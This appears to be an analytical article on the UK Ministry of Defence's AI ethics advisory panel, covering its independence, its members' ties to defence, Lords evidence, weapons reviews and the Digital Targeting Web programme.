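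Another comment was that it would be "questionable" to give up robustness and reliability for speed. On this view, the MOD should focus on human-centricity and how well people and machines work together. But people also need time to learn a system, and participants had said earlier in the meeting that commanders would need a deeper understanding of AI than a basic training package could provide.

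The minutes record no agreed advice or follow-up action on urgent purchases. The panel did not return to the subject in its three remaining meetings. JSP 936 leaves the MOD some room to buy quickly, because a team that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it after assessing the extra risk. The risk's owner must understand the uncertainty and explain the risks to those involved in operating the system.

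### The toolkit and the Senior Officers

JSP 936 requires ethical risk assessments, but the MOD left detailed guidance on them for a second part. In September 2024, Dstl showed the panel a toolkit intended for that part. A team begins with a quick assessment of a project's benefits, ethical risks and possible safeguards, using a five-question template, question sheets on the principles and a library of examples. If the risk is medium or higher, the team should consult specialists and stakeholders in the project. High and very high risks need approval at a more senior level, with support from ethics experts.

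Participants asked who would keep the risk log up to date and where the MOD would find the experts. They suggested offering fewer options at the second stage and collecting feedback from users. The minutes do not show whether Dstl made these changes.

The question about experts proved a good one. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Senior Officers' first annual statements, identifies the supply of suitably qualified people as the most significant challenge in every statement.

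Officials told the panel in September 2024 that the MOD had appointed 18 Senior Officers, one for each defence organisation. The 2025 summary lists 17 organisations and does not explain the difference. The officers are responsible for governance, training and culture, but do not test or certify AI systems. More than half of the organisations had introduced ethics guidance and training, and a minority were not yet using AI. The MOD judged that governance matched the level of AI activity, although it described its work on responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement because the summary does not reproduce the statements behind it or their evidence.

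In February 2025 the DAU said it would present an analysis of the statements at the panel's next meeting. The minutes of that meeting do not mention this analysis. The public summary, published in the meantime, may have replaced it.

### Agentic AI and targeting

The tenth meeting was about agentic AI, systems that can act towards a goal with some independence. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, described how language models were developing from chatbots into agents that could carry out tasks. Steven Meers of Dstl discussed uses in logistics and command, along with risks such as false outputs and the loss of human skills.

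Colosimo argued that "unbounded agency would create unbounded risk". He recommended operator-set limits, independent safeguards, and checks while a system runs. He thought engineers could adapt existing methods to police swarms of physical machines, but that this might be harder for cyber tools. The minutes also record concerns that several agents would create several points of failure, and that people are bad at describing what they want. Participants thought that existing tests did not adequately measure how people and machines performed together. Lincoln asked what this meant for the Ministry of Defence's AI policy, but the minutes do not record a clear answer.

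By December 2025, the DAU was planning to update the 2022 policy to reflect ChatGPT, other technical changes and that year's Strategic Defence Review. Members wanted more attention to the ethical risks of *not* using AI and to agentic AI and cyber security. They suggested case studies showing how teams had made trade-offs between the principles. According to the minutes, they also criticised the Strategic Defence Review for not sufficiently recognising the MOD's responsibility for shaping law and norms on military AI.

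The same meeting included the panel's fullest published discussion of AI in the use of force. The Lords committee had asked the government to expand the panel's remit to cover autonomous weapons and the use of the principles in armed conflict. In February 2024 the government replied that the terms of reference already covered both. Yet later minutes mention autonomous weapons only briefly. Lee suggested discussing public perceptions of them in September 2024, but the topic was not on the agenda for either of the next two meetings.

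Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute spoke in December 2025 about decision support systems, which organise information and can help commanders choose targets. Such a system might mistake a civilian for a combatant. He argued that the error causes harm only if a person believes and acts on it, so safeguards should help users challenge, correct or disregard the output.

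Participants said that AI used well before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" influence on it, and that commanders may combine the results of many smaller tasks in which AI played a part. Commanders cannot challenge an AI output if they do not know it shaped the advice. Participants therefore suggested that future doctrine should cover how to record where AI had contributed and how people had checked it.

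## How independent was the panel, and how far did its advice reach?

The panel's external members could criticise the MOD, and some did publicly, but the official who usually chaired their meetings was also in charge of getting the ministry to use AI. Their advice reached policy, guidance and training. The published minutes do not show that they ever reviewed a weapon before the armed forces used it.

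### The chair's two jobs

On 7 September 2023 Lincoln, then the panel's chair, told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that he was the official with overall responsibility to ministers for carrying out the Defence AI Strategy. In *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2024), the transcript of a House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee hearing on 19 March, he added that the DAU reported to him and that he chaired the group that managed the delivery of AI across the ministry.

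The DAU was also the panel's secretariat and wrote many of the drafts it discussed. A member who thought the MOD was adopting AI too quickly therefore had to persuade the person responsible for adopting it, whose staff had prepared the meeting. Members could suggest topics, but officials did not have to take them up.

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. An outside chair would have been freer to criticise, but would then have had to take the criticism to someone like Lincoln. With Lincoln in the room, members could speak directly to an official who could act on their advice. How much this helped depends on what he did afterwards, and the minutes contain little about that. They mostly show him welcoming presentations and reporting on the MOD's progress.

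### Members' ties to defence

Lord Browne was more concerned about the members. In spring 2023 he asked Taddeo whether anyone had ever asked her about her interests, and whether the MOD or the government had funded research by academics on the panel. According to Drone Wars UK, she answered that these were "very good questions, which the MoD should address".

At least three external members had financial or professional ties to the MOD or its suppliers. Colosimo worked for BAE Systems and by December 2025 was the company's head of group science and technology. BAE is one of the MOD's largest contractors and has an interest in what the ministry buys. Drone Wars UK, for example, assumes that BAE hopes to build a new armed drone for Britain.

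Taddeo received research funding from Dstl. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) minutes of April 2023 describe the study she presented that day as providing the approach and evidence "needed to underpin the MOD's policy making". She was helping to make the policy on which she was also an outside adviser. The MOD acknowledged her connection to Dstl in its attendance lists, which gave her title as Dstl Ethics Fellow at the Alan Turing Institute.

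Whetham's tie was the 2024 Dstl contract for an AI ethics training tool. His team won it by competition, working with a firm called Compass Ethics. The team had already produced a pack of playing cards with military ethics questions for soldiers to discuss, and planned something similar for AI developers. He presented the work to the panel that September. According to the Ministry of Defence minutes, the discussion was friendly, and Lincoln suggested the tool could also help train senior leaders.

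There is no evidence that a supplier's engineer favoured rules his company could easily meet, or that an academic with an MOD contract hesitated to offend a customer, though both were risks. Taddeo used her appearance before the Lords to ask for a body that could veto the MOD's operations, which suggests that Dstl's funding had not silenced her. Drone Wars UK treated her closeness to the ministry as a reason to take her criticism more seriously than a campaigner's.

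These ties also helped make these members useful. Colosimo knew how engineers limit and test autonomous machines. Lee knew the academic literature and also knew the Royal Air Force from the inside. Cartlidge told the Lords committee that Lee had been a chaplain there from 2001 to 2008. A panel with no links to defence would have looked independent more easily, but it would have had more trouble telling when an official's answer was incomplete.

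The usual remedy is to let informed people take part but publish their interests, which the UK Ministry of Defence had promised to do in the panel's terms of reference. According to the ministry's minutes, Moore-Bick added at the first meeting that members would have to state conflicts of interest upfront and might need to miss parts of future meetings.

In May 2024 the DAU was still promising to collect the information, but the MOD seems never to have published it. The September 2024 and December 2025 minutes do not mention it. At the September 2024 meeting, Whetham presented a product his team was making under an MOD contract. The minutes name the contract and the competition, but they do not record a declaration of interest or whether he stayed while others discussed the product.

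### Critics inside the panel

Lincoln told the Lords committee that the panel included "critics of government policy", so that the MOD would hear a balanced view. Moyes was the clearest example. His organisation, Article 36, campaigns for tighter rules on weapons, and he publicised fellow campaigners' objections to the MOD's policy on autonomous weapons on the day the policy came out. The MOD kept him on the panel, and he attended its meeting in December 2025. His continued membership is better evidence of independence than the phrase "critical friend", because it shows that a member could publicly oppose the ministry and keep his seat.

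Still, Moyes was the only external member from a campaign group, and the panel had no decisions to vote on, so officials decided how much weight to give his objections. Lee's proposal to report dissenting views would have let outsiders see more of what the critics opposed, but the planned annual report never appeared.

### What the Lords heard

Taddeo told the committee that the panel was "a good effort in the right direction". Drone Wars UK reported that she thought every defence organisation needed something like it. But she said that a 90-minute meeting with many well-prepared experts "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues, and she hoped nobody would consider the panel enough to ensure ethical behaviour.

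She was particularly worried about what would happen after the MOD published its principles. She compared them to the principles in a constitution, which are broad and can conflict with one another. Practitioners left to apply them alone might turn them into simple operational measures and miss the need to balance one against another.

The Bishop of Coventry put a similar concern to Lincoln and Cartlidge in September. He said the committee had consistently heard praise for the principles and doubts about how the MOD applied them. Lincoln pointed to the rulebook that became JSP 936. The bishop then asked whether the panel, or another body, could help check that this worked. Lincoln replied only that the MOD could "reflect on that".

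Lord Clement-Jones, another committee member, was surprised to hear Lincoln say that the MOD treated AI like any other new technology, and asked what the ethical principles added in that case. Lincoln explained that they dealt with risks particular to AI, such as bias, while the MOD's ordinary safety and legal checks still applied.

The committee's report of December 2023 called for a wider remit for the panel. The government replied that the terms of reference already covered autonomous weapons. The wording did cover them, but the terms only allowed members to advise on policies about weapons. Under them, members had no right to see a particular weapon or to be consulted before the MOD used it.

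The panel discussed the report in January 2024. According to the Ministry of Defence minutes, participants welcomed its attention to openness and called the committee's engagement impressive. One comment was that the report's message, "Proceed with caution", matched the MOD's approach. The minutes do not name the speaker, so it is unclear whether this came from an official or an external member. Another comment was that the MOD needed to do more work on what human control should look like in systems with different degrees of autonomy.

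At the same meeting Moore-Bick described ways to give the panel more to do. It could look at more case studies, and members could advise on the work of the Defence AI Centre, which helps the armed forces develop and adopt AI. Members liked these ideas, though neither would have given them a say in whether a project went ahead.

It has since become easier to expect openness from bodies of this kind. The Government Digital Service (GDS) has a Responsible AI Advisory Panel, whose members include Ramchurn. Its web page already has a place for the minutes of future meetings, whereas the MOD took three years to publish its panel's first minutes.

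### Did the ethics lag behind the technology?

Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, based its main criticism on the panel's own terms, under which members were supposed to advise on ethical principles, a framework for applying them, and the processes for governing AI. It argued that by August 2023 the MOD had produced only the principles, while work on AI systems was going ahead at full speed. It blamed the ministry for this and thought the panel's members had "a keen appetite for their work".

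Lieutenant General Copinger-Symes's evidence to the Lords the next month partly supports the charge. He said the MOD had used commercial AI tools to find safe places and gatherings of civilians during the recent evacuation from Sudan. The armed forces were therefore using AI on operations before the MOD issued its detailed rules. However, he said the military's own recognition systems, which might help identify targets, were mostly still in research and development.

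The MOD also seems to have moved more slowly on AI than "full speed" suggests. Much of the technology was late, as were the ethical rules meant to govern it. At the Commons hearing in March 2024 the chair, Emma Lewell-Buck, said that witnesses had described a "say-do gap" between the ministry's rhetoric on AI and what it had done. Cartlidge accepted that defence AI was "certainly nascent". When an MP asked whether the MOD had the resources and skills to keep up, Copinger-Symes replied that "the easy answer is no".

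The campaigners and some of the panel also disagreed about what ethical principles are for. In July 2022 one member said that the principles "couldn't be seen as obstacles". Drone Wars UK replied that principles which never obstruct unethical conduct are pointless. The idea that ethics should help the MOD move faster was still popular in December 2025, when, according to the ministry's minutes, members said that clear boundaries let people make decisions with confidence. Both views can be right, because a clear limit saves time for teams working well within it but must also stop teams that go beyond it. The panel had no veto, so it could not enforce such a limit.

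### Taddeo's "stick"

Taddeo told the Lords that the MOD should fill this gap by creating a separate board to oversee how it put the principles into practice. The board would be "a panel with a stick", able to veto or review operations, and would have to meet high standards of transparency and accountability.

Under the method in her paper for the MOD, the board would tolerate a smaller shortfall against the principles when the risk was greater. It might, for instance, accept a poor explanation from software that schedules repairs but reject the same explanation from software that recommends targets. The method allows for the fact that few systems satisfy every principle completely. Unlike the five principles, it also requires someone to say how much of a shortfall is too much.

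Members heard about her research in April 2023. Jaya-Ratnam endorsed her approach, though the MOD blacked out the details. Another speaker, whose name the ministry also removed, argued that international humanitarian law already contained ethical elements and suggested that a "discursive ethics board" might consider what could be done in policy. Such a board would have been much closer to the existing panel than to what Taddeo wanted.

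The main difficulty with a veto is that a board that could block an operation would have to answer for the consequences, just as ministers answer to Parliament for military operations and commanders answer for their orders. Most of the panel had not wanted formal powers in 2022. Taddeo's plan was compatible with this because it would have created a new body and left the panel as it was.

JSP 936 resembles part of her plan in that greater ethical risks need more senior approval, but officials and ministers, rather than an independent board, give that approval.

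### Did the panel review weapons?

The MOD checks new weapons through a separate procedure. Lincoln told the Lords committee that no weapon could enter service without a legal review under Article 36, the treaty rule on new weapons. The ministry's lawyers and other specialists carry out these reviews at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre in Shrivenham. Lincoln did not mention any role for the ethics panel.

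AI makes the reviews harder, because a system that learns may change after the lawyers have approved it. Lincoln said that a weapon whose behaviour had changed substantially would need another review. Copinger-Symes said the MOD was looking at how to check systems that learn in the field, but was "probably not there yet".

Lord Browne asked whether a weapon could pass the review if even its builders did not understand its inner workings. Without clearly answering yes or no, Lincoln said that people needed to understand how a weapon operated and that the MOD had to show it was reliable. Lord Browne also asked when the MOD would go back to publishing the outcomes of its reviews. Cartlidge said only that publication was subject to national security.

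A weapon can be lawful and still fall short of the MOD's ethical principles, so a legal review does not replace the panel's advice. Cartlidge believed that humanitarian law was the best way to regulate autonomous weapons internationally, because it was well understood and widely accepted. Taddeo was less confident, and in her evidence she named weapons as an area "where we do not have legal compliance set yet".

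The panel looked at individual projects, including Lee's system for treating casualties and MOD work on surveillance and command, but none of this was a review of a weapon before use. When members discussed urgent purchases in May 2024, officials asked them about the buying process, not about a product. The closest members came to the legal reviews was suggesting that future AI toolkits include guidance on them, according to the Ministry of Defence minutes of that meeting. The blacked-out passages from earlier meetings could conceal a weapons review, but this is unlikely because Taddeo told the Lords that reviewing operations was outside the panel's remit.

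### The replacement and the Digital Targeting Web

Members had no obvious reason to think the December 2025 meeting would be their last. The minutes describe the panel as "highly relevant" to the MOD's use of AI. By November 2026 the MOD had reportedly replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, which had not yet met.

In August 2026, the panel's UK Ministry of Defence web page still described the panel in the present tense, and the page's introduction did not mention the new group, its members or its remit.

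During this gap, one of the MOD's most ambitious uses of AI, the Digital Targeting Web, attracted public attention. The planned network would link sensors, such as satellites and drones, to commanders and weapons. AI would help commanders identify targets, and the aim is to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. On 13 November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published a story on the programme. MOD slides about the network included the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception".

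This is difficult to reconcile with the tone of the MOD's published policy, which *JSP936 Part1* grounds in "the importance of meaningful human control", exercised through human involvement appropriate to the context. Whether the slides contradict the policy depends on what would be autonomous. Automatically sorting images or passing messages between systems would raise few objections, but automatically choosing and attacking targets would raise many. Even then, the MOD might argue that people had been sufficiently involved by setting the limits in advance. Moyes's fellow campaigners had complained in 2022 about this flexibility.

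Al Carns, the armed forces minister, had also suggested that the policy might loosen. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, he told the Financial Times that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not observe the same limits. He was talking about removing the human in exceptional cases, whereas in the slides human involvement was the exception.

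The MOD's targeting plans alarmed campaigners. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) raised concerns about human control, civilian casualties and what he called the MOD's failure to record civilian harm. Chris Cole, director of Drone Wars UK, argued in Computer Weekly that faster targeting erodes human oversight and would inevitably kill more civilians. Better information could also prevent mistakes, so "inevitably" is too strong, but people with less time to check a recommendation are less likely to notice that it is wrong.

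Analysts closer to the armed forces also want safeguards. RUSI, a London defence think tank, published *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* in August 2026 to inform work on the Digital Targeting Web. The paper supports faster targeting and more delegation of authority, noting that the United States and Israel reportedly carried out nearly 900 strikes on Iran in the first 12 hours of their February 2026 attack. But it also calls for robust protection of civilians and clear frameworks for human control and accountability. It describes the seamless connection of every sensor, decision-maker and weapon as more a vision than an operational reality.

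The panel discussed AI in targeting at its last reported meeting, but the minutes do not mention the Digital Targeting Web by name. If the panel had continued, officials could have asked members about the programme but would not have had to, and the members could not have stopped it.
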